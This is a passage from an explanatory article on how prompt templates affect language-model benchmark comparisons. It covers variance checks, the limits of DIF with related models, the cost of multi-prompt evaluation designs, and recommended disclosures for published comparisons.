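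A simpler check needs only one model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measures how much a model's average score varies across templates, then compares that variance with the variance across templates on each question, averaged over questions. Suppose a model gets only the first two of four questions right with one template and only the last two with another. Its average score is 50% both times, so the first variance is 0, but the second is 0.25. The difference reflects how the template's effect changes from question to question, along with any run-to-run noise. If a model's average score is stable only because gains and losses happen to balance, it is more likely to change on a different set of questions than the average score of a model whose answers are stable.

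### Limits of the checks

DIF needs many models in each group, and most comparisons have few. Desai and colleagues' 53 models come from 31 families, an average of fewer than two per family. Large public leaderboards have more models, but many of them are closely related. Paquin and Jain started with 1,000 open models and found only 869 distinct ones, in 50 combinations of family and size.

Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so 20 related models provide less information than 20 independent ones. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, their average is only about as precise as that of two independent models. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families instead of single models when they calculated their intervals. Builders of large benchmarks can use DIF, but an evaluator comparing five models will learn more by running them under several prompts.

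That approach gives imprecise estimates when there are few prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* used simulated data with four prompts to estimate the variance due to prompts, and the 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996, a 62-fold range. For the interaction between prompt and model, the interval ran from 0.003 to 0.052. An evaluator with four or five prompts can notice a large interaction but can't measure it well, and an estimate near zero doesn't prove that the prompt is neutral.

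There is also no neutral prompt to use as a reference, not even an empty one. If model A leads under one reasonable prompt and model B leads under another, the data show that the choice of prompt matters but not which result is fairer, because that depends on what the comparison is for.

Cost limits these checks. Five models answering 500 questions once under one prompt produce 2,500 answers. Eight prompts with two runs each would raise that to 40,000. Using PromptEval or assigning each question a random prompt can reduce the number. A pilot on 100 questions would need 8,000 answers, enough to reveal large interactions. Very large designs may be unnecessary. In the safety test in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using three judge prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each.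 Using five prompts and running every combination eight times cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the single-prompt, single-judge cost.

### What to disclose

A published comparison should give readers enough to repeat these checks or to see that nobody ran them. It should include:

- the full system prompt and prompt template, who wrote them, and which models the authors tried them on first
- the finished input for one question per open model, with the version of the chat template
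- the model version, provider, test dates, temperature, reasoning setting and output limit for each model
- each model's rates of refusals, unreadable answers and format errors, and how the grader scored them
- every model's score under every prompt, including prompts that the evaluator tried and dropped
- how the evaluator chose the prompts, and whether the intervals cover new prompts, new questions or only repeated runs
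- the estimated interaction between model and prompt, with its interval
- the raw answers and the result for each question, where the benchmark's security and licence allow it

The last item lets other people run analyses that the evaluator didn't think of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that results for individual questions help researchers find faulty questions and detect when a benchmark is partly measuring something else, such as formatting. Desai and colleagues released their question-level results for all 56 benchmarks.

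The headline should be no stronger than the checks allow. For the five-prompt example, an accurate headline would be "A scored 1 point higher than B on average over five system prompts (95% interval −2.2 to 4.2), leading under three and trailing under two." An evaluator who ran only the first prompt would report a 3-point lead for A, and should at least add that it came from a single prompt.
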